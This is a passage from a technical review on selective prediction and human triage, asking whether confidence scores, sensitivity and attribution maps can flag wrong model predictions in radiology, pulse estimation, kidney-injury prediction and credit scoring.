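If costs matter more than capacity, we can compare the cost of a review, $R$, with the cost of a missed error, $M$. Reviewing a case with probability $p$ of being wrong saves $pM$ on average if the reviewer always corrects errors. It is therefore worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{R}{M}.$$

If a review costs \$20 and an error costs \$400, staff should review every case with more than a 5% chance of being wrong. One kind of error is often worse than the other. For example, if missing a pneumonia is worse than treating a healthy patient, predictions of "healthy" need a lower review threshold than predictions of "pneumonia".

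Researchers also set thresholds using statistical criteria that don't account for cost or review capacity. *Deep learning segmentation with uncertainty quantification for spinal tuberculosis* uses the Youden index, which maximises the share of unreliable outputs flagged plus the share of reliable outputs left alone. Its threshold flagged 84.3% of unreliable outputs and left 79.6% of reliable ones alone. At the same rates, a rule applied to 1,000 predictions, 100 of them wrong, would flag 84 errors and 184 correct predictions. A team that can review only 200 predictions could not check all 268.

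### What 200 reviews can achieve

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 predictions are wrong, that staff can review 200, and that they correct every error they see:

| How staff choose the 200 cases | Errors reviewed | Errors left among the other 800 | Error rate among the 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 20 | 80 | 10% |
| By a warning score | 40 | 60 | 7.5% |
| By a perfect score | 100 | 0 | 0% |

The middle row is one point on the score's risk–coverage curve, with a risk of 7.5% at 80% coverage. The score doubles the number of errors that staff catch, but 60% of the errors still go unreviewed, and 160 of the 200 reviews are of correct predictions.

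Random review is too weak a baseline, though. If confidence alone would have caught 36 errors, adding sensitivity accounts for only four of the 40. A test on 1,000 cases can't reliably detect a difference that small. Suppose the combined score catches ten errors that confidence misses, and misses six that confidence catches. The difference of four then has a standard error of about $\sqrt{10+6} = 4$. With 10,000 cases and the same proportions, the difference is 40 and the standard error is about 13.

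Some reviews are also worth reserving for randomly chosen cases from the accepted group. Otherwise staff never learn the true labels in that group and won't notice if its error rate rises.

### When reviewers make mistakes

Now suppose that reviewers correct a share $r$ of the wrong predictions they see and change a share $s$ of the correct ones to something wrong. The number of errors among all 1,000 cases after review is

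$$100 - 40r + 160s.$$

Perfect reviewers leave 60 errors. With $r = 0.8$ and $s = 0.05$, 76 remain. With $r = 0.8$ and $s = 0.2$, reviewers introduce as many errors as they remove, and the review achieves nothing. The cost threshold also rises, because reviewing is only worthwhile if $prM - (1-p)sM > R$, or

$$p > \frac{R/M + s}{r + s}.$$

This assumes that an error introduced by a reviewer is as bad as a missed one. With $R/M = 0.05$, $r = 0.8$ and $s = 0.05$, the threshold rises from 5% to about 12%.

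Reviewers' mistakes can also change which cases are worth sending for review. A reviewer may do no better than the model on an ambiguous scan, even if the model's estimated chance of error is high. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, therefore chose their rule to maximise the combined accuracy of the person and the model, while limiting the share of cases that people review. Their task was to detect animals in photos from automatic wildlife cameras. The model was right 97.2% of the time and an individual person 96.1%, but choosing the better of the two for each photo would have given 99.4%. To fit such a rule, a developer needs reviewers' past answers as well as the true labels.

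How often reviewers correct an error depends partly on whether they see the model's prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) asked 259 clinicians to choose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure. On the conditions that the model tended to get wrong, clinicians were right 62% of the time without AI and 50% of the time when they saw its predictions. With these figures for $r$, reviewers would correct about 25 of the 40 errors in the example without seeing the predictions, and 20 after seeing them.

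Another group saw the message that the model "defers to you" instead of the doubtful predictions. This partly restored their accuracy, but compared with clinicians working without AI, they significantly more often failed to treat conditions that needed treatment. This was especially true of clinicians who had not used AI in their practice before. Jabbour and colleagues used the true diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold, so only about 11% of the withheld predictions were correct. With the warning score in the example, 80% of them would be correct, so clinicians would lose a lot more useful advice.

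Bondi and colleagues got a more encouraging result with wildlife photos. People judged the photos more accurately when they knew that the model had deferred but did not see its prediction. Their task was a single yes-or-no question, whereas the clinicians saw predictions for some of a patient's conditions and not for others. The clinicians may have taken a missing prediction as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had been instructed otherwise.

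Wrong suggestions can have a far larger effect than Jabbour and colleagues measured. The review article *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which probably built trust, and nothing marked the wrong ones as doubtful. A flag might have helped, but it is safer to have reviewers record their own answer before they see the model's.

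### The gap between a real and an ideal ranking

Rabanser and Papernot study selective classifiers, which are models that can decline to make a prediction. A triage rule that sends the declined cases to a person is one example. Rabanser and Papernot define the selective-classification gap as the difference between the accuracy a perfect ordering would achieve on the accepted cases and the accuracy the real score achieves.

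Let $a$ be the model's accuracy on all cases and $c$ the share of cases accepted. A perfect ordering ranks every correct prediction ahead of every wrong one, so accuracy on the accepted cases is 1 if $c \le a$ and $a/c$ if $c > a$. In the example, $a = 0.9$ and $c = 0.8$, so the ideal accuracy is 1, which is 0.075 above the actual accuracy of 0.925. If staff could review only 50 cases, even a perfect ordering would leave 50 errors among the other 950.

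Rabanser and Papernot prove that the gap is at most the sum of five terms:

- Bayes noise is the error rate that even the best possible classifier would have on the accepted cases, because identical inputs can have different labels.
- Approximation error is the additional error on those cases because the actual model is worse than the best possible one.
- Ranking error is the accuracy lost by accepting the wrong cases. It equals the average chance of being correct among the most reliable share $c$ of cases, minus the same average among the cases that the score accepts.
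- Statistical noise comes from measuring accuracy on a limited number of test cases.
- The remaining slack comes from imperfect training and from differences between the training data and the data in use.

A warning score affects only which cases the system accepts, so it can't fix a poor classifier or noisy labels. Suppose 800 of the 1,000 predictions each have a 95% chance of being right and the other 200 have a 70% chance. On average, the large group has 40 errors and the small one has 60. Ranking by these true chances would send the small group to review, catching 60 errors and leaving a 5% error rate among the accepted predictions. The score in the example catches only 40 errors because it sends 120 cases from the small group and 80 from the large one. Ranking error therefore accounts for 2.5 points of its 7.5-point gap, and the other 5 would remain even if the score ranked every case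 by its true chance of being right.

### Why recalibration rarely helps

Developers often recalibrate a model so that its confidence matches observed accuracy. If predictions with 99% confidence are right only 90% of the time, and those with 95% confidence only 80%, recalibration replaces 99% with 90% and 95% with 80%. The order stays the same, so staff review the same 200 cases and miss the same errors. This is true of any monotone recalibration, meaning one that never ranks a less confident case above a more confident one. Recalibration is still useful for the cost threshold, which needs accurate probabilities.

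Temperature scaling, which divides all logits by a constant $T$, can't change how cases rank by confidence in binary classification, but it occasionally can with more classes. Rabanser and Papernot give an example of two cases with logits (−2, −3, −3) and (0, −0.1, −3). The first has higher confidence at $T = 1$ (0.576 against 0.512), but the second does at $T = 3$ (0.428 against 0.411). Such swaps require finely tuned logits. In experiments on CIFAR-100, temperature scaling made the probabilities more accurate but left the gap largely unchanged. Averaging five separately trained networks reduced the gap most, because it changed the ranking.

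They also trained a small network to predict errors from a classifier's internal features. They compared its squared error with that of the classifier's own confidence and tracked the network's advantage during training. On CIFAR-10 the advantage hardly changed, which suggests that confidence already contained most of the available information. On CIFAR-100 and a dataset of car models, it grew considerably. Correcting overconfidence can lower the squared error without changing how predictions are ranked. But the network's advantage over temperature-scaled confidence also grew, so overconfidence probably isn't the whole explanation.

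These results are the strongest general argument for combining sensitivity with confidence. An error model that uses the gradient norm can change the order of the cases, which monotone recalibration can't do. This helps only if the new order is better, and Rabanser and Papernot did not test input gradients or attributions. Ensembles are a strong alternative, and Gillis and Trappenberg call them the gold standard for estimating uncertainty.

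A warning score that ranks predictions better overall can still be unfair to some groups. Rabanser and Papernot warn that selective classifiers may defer more often for some groups than for others, and that an institution could use uncertainty as an excuse to avoid serving certain people. A lender that sends doubtful applications to a slower manual process should therefore compare review rates and error rates between groups.

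### Should reviewers see a number or a heatmap?

Software can sort 1,000 cases by a warning score before anyone looks at them. A person has to interpret each heatmap, so using heatmaps to decide which cases need review would mean looking at all 1,000. Heatmaps could still help reviewers with the 200 cases they receive, but the evidence for this is mixed.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2020), in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells animal classifiers. The participants saw photos of dogs with the model's predicted breeds and attribution maps, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend selling the model. The median ratings for three of the models were:

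| Model | Gradient | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Relies on the background | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Trained with some wrong labels | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Participants firmly rejected the model trained with wrong labels, mainly because they saw that its predictions were wrong. Most noticed that the maps for the model that relied on the background did not highlight what they expected, but some still recommended that model. Adebayo and colleagues caution that people may rely less on predicted labels in tasks where they have no expertise. The participants also judged whole models, whereas a reviewer in triage judges one prediction at a time.

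Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, compared heatmaps and numbers more directly. They gave visual puzzles to 100 students, 80 of whom also received AI answers, 60% of them correct. These 80 were in four groups, which saw the answer alone or with a heatmap, the predicted probabilities or a written explanation. Average accuracy in the four groups ranged from 53.5% to 60.5%, with no significant differences. Students who saw probabilities corrected wrong AI answers most often, but only 37.5% of the time. Each heatmap was min–max scaled, so it could not show whether the model was unusually sensitive to that puzzle.

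Cohen and colleagues then calculated what would have happened under a simple rule that accepted the AI's answer when the gap between its top two probabilities was large and otherwise used the student's. Accuracy would have risen from 60.5% to 69.5%. The rule corrected fewer wrong answers than the students had (31.2%), but it accepted 95.0% of the correct ones, compared with 75.8% for the students. Much of the benefit of triage may therefore come from stopping people from overruling correct predictions. The calculation reused the same students' responses, so a new group might gain less.

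In a study of bone X-rays, Rainey, Bond and colleagues (2025), in *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, showed 94 radiographers and students a heatmap, followed by the AI's diagnosis with its confidence as a percentage. Their accuracy at each stage was:

| Cases | Without AI | After the heatmap | After the diagnosis and confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disease or injury present | 62.7% | 58.5% | 70.3% |
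| AI correct | 49.2% | 49.2% | 62.6% |
| AI wrong | 62.3% | 58.8% | 57.5% |

The heatmap significantly lowered accuracy when there was something to find. The next stage raised accuracy, but we can't tell whether the confidence percentage contributed, because participants always saw it with a diagnosis. The AI's mistakes still misled participants when the percentage was shown, including one mistake with a confidence of 99.3%. A warning based on sensitivity might catch some confident errors like this, but only if the model's output also changes steeply around that input.

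Heatmaps have helped people with a visual search task. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) describes a factory inspection task in which heatmaps raised the share of circuit-board defects that inspectors found from 82.0% to 93.0%, without slowing them down. The heatmap directed inspectors to a spot on the board, where they could check for themselves whether a component was faulty.

A heatmap normalised per instance can't show how strong the evidence is overall, which causes problems when people also use it to judge that strength. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, radiologists named heatmaps and confidence levels as the most essential information to show, and one valued the heatmap for showing "how much it's suspicious in each spot". None of these experiments tested whether displaying the attribution's size beside the map, as suggested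 earlier, would help reviewers find errors.

A small study, *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), suggests that a numerical warning may be more useful with an explanation. Five medical experts judged a model's classifications of blood cells, and uncertainty scores alone did not prevent overconfidence in the model's predictions. Adding an explanation of where the uncertainty came from made the experts more confident in correct predictions and less confident in errors with high uncertainty scores. The effect was mixed for errors with low scores, and some experts became more confident in the wrong answer because the explanation matched their own doubts about the image.

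## Do attributions flag wrong predictions in medicine?

In medical studies so far, adding attributions to a model's confidence has done little or nothing to help flag wrong predictions. The most thorough test, on chest radiographs, found no useful gain at any of three sites. Several smaller studies had more encouraging results, but none checked whether attributions help beyond confidence alone. All of these studies used the attribution's pattern or the order of the features, so attribution magnitude remains untested.

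### Chest radiographs at three sites

Chapagai and colleagues trained two image classifiers, a convolutional network (DenseNet-121) and a vision transformer (ViT-B/16), on radiographs from the NIH Clinical Center, a US hospital. They tested both on 21,834 other radiographs from the same hospital, 720 from Stanford Hospital (the CheXpert dataset) and 3,000 from two hospitals in Hanoi (VinDr-CXR). For each radiograph, each model predicted whether each of up to 12 findings, such as pneumonia or an enlarged heart, was present, for a total of 303,768 predictions per model. Between 47% and 66% of the positive predictions were wrong, depending on the model and the site.

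They summarised each attribution map by its enrichment:

$$E = \frac{\text{share of the attribution that falls in the chest}}{\text{share of the image that the chest covers}}.$$

If the chest covers 60% of the image and contains 90% of the attribution, the enrichment is 1.5. An evenly spread map has an enrichment of 1. Dividing by the chest's share of the image accounts for differences in how hospitals frame radiographs. The chest outline came from automatic segmentation and contained, on average, 96% to 99% of the area that radiologists had marked as abnormal. Attribution outside the chest is therefore almost certainly in the wrong place.

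The main baseline was the margin. Chapagai and colleagues also measured how much the prediction changed when they mirrored the image. They combined the two in a logistic regression, with and without enrichment, fitted it on half of the NIH test patients, and tested it on the other half and at the external sites. A developer might calibrate a warning in much the same way before selling the system to other hospitals.

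The results for positive predictions, using Grad-CAM maps, were:

| Model and site | Wrong / all positive predictions | AUROC, enrichment | AUROC, margin | Change in AUROC from adding enrichment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet-121, NIH | 5,908 / 9,296 | 0.484 | 0.646 | +0.0022 |
| DenseNet-121, CheXpert | 226 / 480 | 0.487 | 0.607 | −0.0087 |
| DenseNet-121, VinDr-CXR | 656 / 1,160 | 0.618 | 0.685 | −0.0233 |
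| ViT-B/16, NIH | 6,267 / 9,603 | 0.524 | 0.660 | +0.0002 |
| ViT-B/16, CheXpert | 330 / 679 | 0.536 | 0.656 | +0.0048 |
| ViT-B/16, VinDr-CXR | 946 / 1,502 | 0.522 | 0.681 | +0.0017 |

At every site, the 95% confidence interval for the change excluded gains above 0.0104.

Enrichment failed because it contained little information about correctness, not because it repeated the confidence. For positive predictions, its correlation with the margin was at most 0.15 in absolute value, so it could have added a lot. Chapagai and colleagues explain that a confident false positive comes from strong evidence for the finding, and that this evidence lies in the chest, as it does for a true positive. Fewer than 3% of DenseNet-121's positive predictions had an enrichment below 1. A check like this might catch a model that relies on text in the corner of the image, but few of these errors seem to come from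 that.

Enrichment is also a coarse measure, since it treats the heart and both lungs as one region. A finer check would need more precise maps. On CheXpert findings that radiologists had located, the peak of the Grad-CAM map fell inside the correct area 57.5% of the time for DenseNet-121 and 38.1% for ViT-B/16. When radiologists marked a single point, it fell inside the correct area 88.8% of the time.

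### Why the relationship reversed between hospitals

DenseNet-121 at VinDr-CXR is the odd case in the table because enrichment was informative there (0.618), yet adding it made the detector clearly worse. At NIH, among predictions with similar confidence, those with more concentrated maps were slightly more often wrong, so the logistic regression gave enrichment a small negative weight (−0.071). At VinDr-CXR, predictions with concentrated maps were more often right, so the weight from NIH shifted the detector's scores in the wrong direction.

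When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector on VinDr-CXR data, the weight became positive (+0.348), but the gain was still only 0.009 (confidence interval −0.008 to 0.024). LIME and SHAP enrichment changed direction between the two sites, as Grad-CAM enrichment did, so the reversal is not specific to one attribution method.

Much of it probably comes from mixing different findings. At NIH, the median enrichment of DenseNet-121's maps was 1.94 for an enlarged heart and 1.44 for infiltration (hazy areas in the lungs). If a hospital has many correct predictions of enlarged hearts and many wrong predictions of infiltration, enrichment will seem to detect errors, even if it can't separate correct from wrong predictions within either finding. At another hospital with a different mix, the relationship can disappear or reverse. Within single findings, the median AUROC of DenseNet-121's enrichment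 was close to chance at both sites (0.51 for NIH and 0.53 for VinDr-CXR).

Label quality may also contribute. Software extracted the NIH labels from radiology reports, whereas five radiologists agreed on each VinDr-CXR label. Some of the NIH "false positives" are probably real findings that the labels missed, and their maps would look like those of correct predictions.

### What this means for triage

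Suppose a hospital accepts the half of DenseNet-121's positive predictions that look most reliable and sends the rest to a person. On VinDr-CXR, 42.1% of the 580 accepted predictions were wrong when selected by largest margin and 50.3% when selected by highest enrichment, compared with 56.6% of all positive predictions. On the NIH data, selecting by enrichment was slightly worse than selecting at random (64.8% wrong, compared with 63.6%).

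Enrichment was more informative about missed findings, but in the opposite direction from what one might expect. Among DenseNet-121's negative predictions on VinDr-CXR, enrichment had an AUROC of 0.221, so the missed finding had a more concentrated map than the correct negative prediction in 78% of pairs. In these misses, the model detected real evidence in the chest, but not enough to reach its threshold. The margin measures closeness to the threshold more directly and had an AUROC of 0.842.

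The most encouraging result for attributions also concerns missed findings. When Chapagai and colleagues refitted the detector at each external site, adding enrichment raised the AUROC by 0.030 for DenseNet-121 and 0.052 for ViT-B/16 at CheXpert, and by 0.024 for DenseNet-121 at VinDr-CXR. This analysis was exploratory, and the weights that produced these gains were absent at NIH. A hospital would therefore need its own labelled cases to benefit, and Chapagai and colleagues think those cases are better used to retune the model's thresholds and confidence scores.

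### What the chest study leaves untested

Enrichment doesn't depend on a map's scale, so the study tests where the attribution lies but not how large it is. For DenseNet-121, adding the size of the Grad-CAM map would probably not have helped much, because the map's total largely repeats the class score, as explained earlier.

The norm of the logit's gradient with respect to the pixels would be a more informative addition, but nobody has yet tested it on these decisions. Each finding has its own logit and sigmoid, so the problem of adding one function to every logit does not arise. Chapagai and colleagues have released their code and trained models, so a follow-up could add the gradient norm to the same logistic regression. The NIH test set is large enough to detect a small effect, since the confidence interval for enrichment's contribution there was only about ±0.003.

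They also didn't test other summaries of the maps, such as disagreement between attribution methods, which was large. They didn't ask radiologists to use the maps either, so the study can't show whether a person would notice something that enrichment misses.

### Scattered attention in brain tumour scans

A small study of brain scans suggests that attributions look different when the model is wrong. In *Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty and Entropy-Thresholded Selective Prediction*, Sharma (2026) trained two networks to classify MRI images as one of three types of tumour or "no tumour", repeated the training five times, and tested the networks on 1,112 images. Sharma estimated uncertainty by running each image through a network 20 times with Monte Carlo dropout, averaging the class probabilities, and computing the entropy of the averages, which is highest when all classes are equally likely.

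Withholding the 5% of images with the highest entropy raised average accuracy on the rest from about 96% to 98% for both networks. A radiologist who reviewed the roughly 56 images withheld for the transformer would see about 21 of its 43 errors. These figures may be optimistic, because the dataset doesn't identify patients, so images of the same patient could be in both the training and test sets.

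This rule did not use the attribution maps. Sharma remarks that attributions for wrong predictions tended to scatter across the image or miss the tumour, but did not measure how often. All eight published examples are confident, correct predictions. Sharma also says that the scattered maps belonged to the high-entropy cases, which the entropy rule already withholds. To find out whether scatter adds information beyond entropy, one would have to measure it and compare it between correct and wrong predictions with similar entropy.

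Even then, the size of the transformer's maps would be uninformative. The maps come from attention rollout, which multiplies the network's attention weights across layers to estimate how information flows from each part of the image. In the standard method, the weights for each position sum to 1, so the total can't vary with the model's sensitivity.

Roddan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Image Classification with Reduced Overconfidence for Tissue Characterisation*, used repeated runs instead to show surgeons which parts of a map to trust. They computed ten maps for each microscope image of a brain tumour, again with Monte Carlo dropout, and divided each pixel's standard deviation across the maps by its mean. This ratio also does not depend on the scale of the values, so a pixel that varies between 8 and 12 gets the same ratio as one that varies between 0.8 and 1.2. They evaluated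 the quality of the averaged maps, but not whether unstable maps accompany wrong diagnoses.

### Attribution-weighted reconstruction error

The strongest reported signal comes from egRUE, the uncertainty score introduced in *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI*. It combines attributions with a measure of how unfamiliar the input is:

1. The first part of the classifier compresses the input into a short list of internal features.
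2. A separate decoder tries to reconstruct the input from these features. The error for feature $j$ is $\epsilon_j = |x_j - \hat x_j|$, and it tends to be large for inputs unlike the training data.
3. Expected gradients, a relative of Integrated Gradients that averages over many baselines, gives each feature an attribution $\phi_j$.
4. The score is the weighted sum of the errors,

$$\sigma = \sum_j \epsilon_j\,\frac{|\phi_j|}{\sum_k |\phi_k|}.$$

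A feature that the decoder reconstructs badly therefore counts for more if it mattered to the prediction.

The researchers tested egRUE on health records for lung cancer (17,464 people) and colorectal cancer (20,689 people), and on images of retinas and blood cells. For lung cancer, egRUE detected failures with an AUROC of 0.835, compared with 0.814 for the entropy of the model's probabilities. For colorectal cancer, both scored 0.812. The lung cancer results varied by about 0.1 between runs, so the 0.02 difference is weak evidence that egRUE is better.

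On retinal images, egRUE reached 0.786, compared with 0.757 for an ensemble, and on blood cells it reached 0.930. But the researchers added images from other sources to both test sets, and half of the blood cell images came from a different dataset. egRUE separated the two sources of blood cell images almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.997, compared with 0.657 for entropy. If the classifier made most of its errors on the added images, a score that separates the sources would appear good at detecting errors. Reporting the AUROC for each source separately would show whether egRUE also detects errors among familiar images.

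The attributions seem to contribute little to egRUE's performance. An unweighted version, which adds up the reconstruction errors, had an area under the risk–coverage curve that was 0.003 to 0.009 higher (worse) on the four datasets. These differences were no larger than the variation between runs.

The researchers compared egRUE with entropy but did not combine them, so the experiments can't show whether egRUE adds information beyond the model's confidence. They also normalised the attributions for each instance so that the weights always sum to 1. Suppose two patients both have reconstruction errors of (0.2, 0.1), but one has attributions of (3, 1) and the other has (0.3, 0.1). Both get a score of 0.175. Without normalisation, their scores would be 0.7 and 0.07.

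The unnormalised version may be worth testing with plain gradients instead of expected gradients. The sum $\sum_j \epsilon_j\,|\partial f/\partial x_j|$ is, to first order, an upper limit on how much the output would change if the reconstruction replaced the input. A large value would mean that the input is unusual in a way that the model is sensitive to. Rerunning the experiments with and without the division by $\sum_k|\phi_k|$ would directly test whether losing the overall size of the attributions matters.

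The user study in the previous section was too small to show whether egRUE's explanations help. The five experts answered only nine questions, and before seeing any explanation they agreed with wrong predictions in 12 of 30 responses. Every expert saw the explanation after the score and then said whether it had changed their confidence, so there was no comparison group.

The nine questions also included no correct predictions with high uncertainty, so an expert who became more doubtful whenever the explanation confirmed that the model was uncertain would have looked well calibrated. In the earlier triage example, 160 of the 200 cases sent for review were correct predictions, and an explanation that makes reviewers doubt those 160 could do more harm than good.

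### Skin coverage in remote pulse measurement

Attributions could also reveal errors in estimating a person's pulse from video of their face. The pulse slightly changes the colour of the skin, so a model that relies on hair or the background can't measure it. In *Explaining RhythmFormer*, Chen and Nordling (2026) therefore expected a model to be more accurate when a larger share of its attribution falls on skin. They called this share skin coverage. It resembles enrichment, but it isn't divided by the area of the skin.

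Their first data were 141 clips of about five seconds each, from 12 people. Across all the clips, skin coverage had a rank correlation with the accuracy of the predicted pulse waveform of 0.31 for attention rollout and 0.24 for Beyond Intuition, a method that combines attention with gradients. But pooling clips from different people could produce this correlation even if coverage can't identify which of a person's clips are accurate. This would happen if the people whose pulses are easier to read also have maps that cover more skin.

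In a larger study, *Cross-Dataset Transfer and Reliability of Explainable Artificial Intelligence for RhythmFormer Remote Photoplethysmography*, Chen and Nordling (2026) avoided this problem by computing each correlation within one person and then averaging over people. They trained eight models for eight recording conditions, including sitting still, speaking, turning the head and cycling, and tested each on 12 new people. This gave 4,001 clips in addition to the original 141.

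They also tested a faithfulness score called SaCo, which measures whether positions with more attribution have a larger effect on the predicted waveform. The map is divided into eight equal groups of positions, and each group is masked in turn. Each pair of groups is then weighted by the difference in their attribution, and pairs in the wrong order count as negative. For example, if three groups have attributions of 6, 3 and 1, the differences are 3, 5 and 2. If only the last pair is in the wrong order, SaCo is (3 + 5 − 2)/10 = 0.6. Scores range from −1 for a fully reversed order to 1 for a perfect one.

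Neither skin coverage nor SaCo was useful for judging how accurate the prediction for a clip was. Of 252 correlations between the various measures, 28 were significant at the 5% level, compared with 13 expected by chance, and the strongest was 0.32. The significant correlations also differed in direction. Six linked skin coverage to heart-rate error with at least a small effect, and in four of those, more coverage went with larger errors. Pooling the clips would have produced 146 significant correlations, some as strong as 0.71. For people sitting still in medium light, the pooled correlation between coverage and waveform accuracy was −0.41, but within individuals it was between −0.16 and +0.13, depending on the method. As in the chest study, mixing different groups created a correlation that was useless for judging individual cases.

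Comparing whole recording conditions gives slightly more support to skin coverage. For Beyond Intuition, conditions with higher median coverage tended to have smaller errors (rank correlation −0.43), whereas SaCo had almost no relationship with error (−0.10). With only eight conditions, the correlation for coverage could easily be chance ($p = 0.29$), and the other three attribution methods did not show it.

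Coverage may still help detect recordings made in dim light. For people sitting still, Beyond Intuition's median coverage fell from 0.79 in medium light to 0.18 in dim light, and the average error rose from 2.0 to 6.2 beats per minute. But when people cycled in medium light, coverage was still 0.70 and the error was 16.1 beats per minute. The attributions were still in the right place, but the predictions were wrong because movement disturbed the signal.

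Neither pulse study included a confidence baseline, so we can't tell whether coverage would add anything to confidence, even in dim light. Both measures also leave out the overall magnitude of the attributions. Chen and Nordling min–max scaled each map before calculating coverage, and multiplying a map by a constant doesn't change SaCo.

### Disagreement between a language model and XGBoost

Another possible warning is that two models give different reasons for their predictions. *LLM Doesn't Know What It Doesn't Know* (Dasula, Desikan and Srivastava, 2026) tested this by predicting acute kidney injury in 300 hospital admissions from 50 items in each patient's record. It compared XGBoost with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small language model far weaker than the leading models of late 2026. For each patient, the language model gave a prediction, a confidence and the five features it ranked as most important.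 XGBoost's top five came from SHAP.

The main measure of disagreement was one minus the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the two lists, which ranges from 0 for identical rankings to 2 for opposite ones. A feature on only one list counted as sixth on the other.

With four worked examples in its prompt, the language model was right for 68.3% of patients, but its stated confidence was about 0.94 almost regardless of the patient. This confidence predicted errors with an AUROC of only 0.533. Dasula and colleagues trained a second XGBoost model to predict whether the language model was right, using several measures of disagreement between the two lists. This second model reached an AUROC of 0.710. With 95 errors among 300 patients, the standard error is about 0.03, so the improvement over the stated confidence is probably real.

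The source of the improvement is unclear, because the error detector also received both models' confidence, and Dasula and colleagues did not test it without the attributions. XGBoost's confidence alone was informative:

| XGBoost's confidence | Patients | Language model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5–0.7 | 35 | 54.3% |
| 0.7–0.85 | 160 | 73.8% |
| 0.85–1 | 105 | 64.8% |

Ranking patients by these three accuracies gives an AUROC of about 0.58 on the same data. The language model did best in the middle band, a pattern that decision trees can learn but a logistic regression on confidence can't. This may partly explain why a logistic regression with the same inputs reached only 0.551.

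An even simpler warning needs no attributions at all. The two models made different predictions for 60 patients, and the language model was wrong for 51 of them. When they made the same prediction, it was wrong for 44 of 240 patients. Flagging every patient for whom the predictions differ would therefore have an AUROC of 0.75, which is at least as good as the trained detector. (A hospital with access to both models could also just use XGBoost, which was right 82.3% of the time.)

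It is also easy to make the lists agree more without improving the predictions much. When the researchers removed the worked examples and put XGBoost's top features in the prompt, the average disagreement fell from 1.54 to 0.88, because the language model repeated many of those features. Its accuracy rose only from 49% to 52%. The language model's lists are its own account of what mattered, and nobody calculated whether those features affected its output. The lists also contain only ranks and directions, so magnitudes can't be recovered from them.

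## Do attributions flag wrong predictions in finance?

There is almost no direct evidence on whether attributions flag wrong predictions in finance. No published study appears to have used an attribution's size or pattern to rank credit or fraud decisions by how likely they are to be wrong. The closest experiments measure how much a credit model's output changes when its inputs change slightly, how stable its explanations are, or how well other uncertainty scores identify errors.

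### What differs from images

A credit model usually has few features, in different units. For example, *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives* (Pratama and Tseng, 2026) predicts loan defaults from 11 features, including age in years, annual income and a loan grade from A to G. On data like these, ensembles of decision trees usually beat neural networks, possibly because splitting at thresholds suits features such as grades and debt ratios. In Pratama and Tseng's comparison, a random forest separated defaulters from other borrowers with an AUROC of 0.940, compared with 0.931 for the best neural network. But tree ensembles have no useful gradient, so we have to measure sensitivity by changing the inputs and rerunning the model.

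Defaults and fraud are also relatively rare, which can make a warning score look better than it is. Suppose 9,000 of 10,000 payments are obviously genuine and all 50 of a model's errors are among the other 1,000. A score that separates these two groups, but ranks payments at random within each, has a failure-detection AUROC of 0.95. A reviewer would still have to check all 1,000 payments to find the 50 errors.

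Finally, a lender learns whether someone repays only if it grants the loan, so an error detector can't learn which refusals were wrong. Among the loans that a model approved, every prediction is "will repay" and every error is a default. Ranking these predictions by their chance of being wrong is therefore the same task as ranking borrowers by risk, and a sensitivity score that improved the ranking would also improve the credit model. A lender could learn about wrong refusals by lending to a small random share of the applicants it would otherwise refuse, but it would have to pay for the extra defaults.

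Human review may also help less than in medicine, where a radiologist can look again for a tumour that is already there. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that a person who reviews a credit application knows no more about the future than the model does. The reviewer can't check, for example, whether the applicant will lose their job next year.

### Measuring sensitivity by finite changes

Take an invented ensemble of three small trees, each of which adds one number to the logit of default:

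| Condition | If true | If false |
|---|---|---|
| Loan exceeds 30% of annual income | +1.2 | −0.6 |
| Income is below \$40,000 | +0.5 | −0.3 |
| At least one missed payment | +0.8 | −0.4 |

An applicant who earns \$41,000 and has never missed a payment asks to borrow \$12,000, which is 29.3% of their income. The logit is −0.6 − 0.3 − 0.4 = −1.3, and the probability of default is 0.21. If their income were 5% lower, at \$38,950, the loan would be 30.8% of it. The first two trees would then give +1.2 and +0.5, raising the logit to 1.3 and the probability of default to 0.79.

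A second applicant earns \$60,000 and is otherwise the same. Their logit is also −1.3, but a 5% drop in income doesn't change it. The model is equally confident about both applicants and has a gradient of zero for both. Their SHAP values are also identical, because both applicants are on the same side of every threshold. Even raw attributions therefore can't be used to distinguish these two cases, but the effect of a finite change in income can.

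The result depends on the size of the change. A 1% drop leaves the first applicant's income at \$40,590, above the threshold, and has no effect. Averaging over $K$ randomly altered copies $x'_1, \dots, x'_K$ makes the result less dependent on any single step:

$$S(x) = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\big|f(x) - f(x'_k)\big|.$$

If the noise has a standard deviation of 3% of income, the first applicant's income falls below \$40,000 in about 21% of copies. When $f$ is the probability of default, $S$ is about 0.12 for the first applicant and nearly zero for the second.

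The altered copies should also be realistic. If we lower the first applicant's income by 5% but don't update the loan-to-income ratio, the probability rises only to 0.38, and the copy describes an applicant who can't exist.

As with gradients, it is better to use the logit for $f$ than the probability, which changes little when the model is confident.

### Unstable predictions in a credit-risk audit

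In an audit from August 2026, Pratama and Tseng tested a combination of four boosted-tree models and a neural network on a public dataset of 32,581 loans. Perturbing the inputs by 1% changed the predicted probability of default by 0.078 on average and by up to 0.328. The average exceeded their own limit of 0.05.

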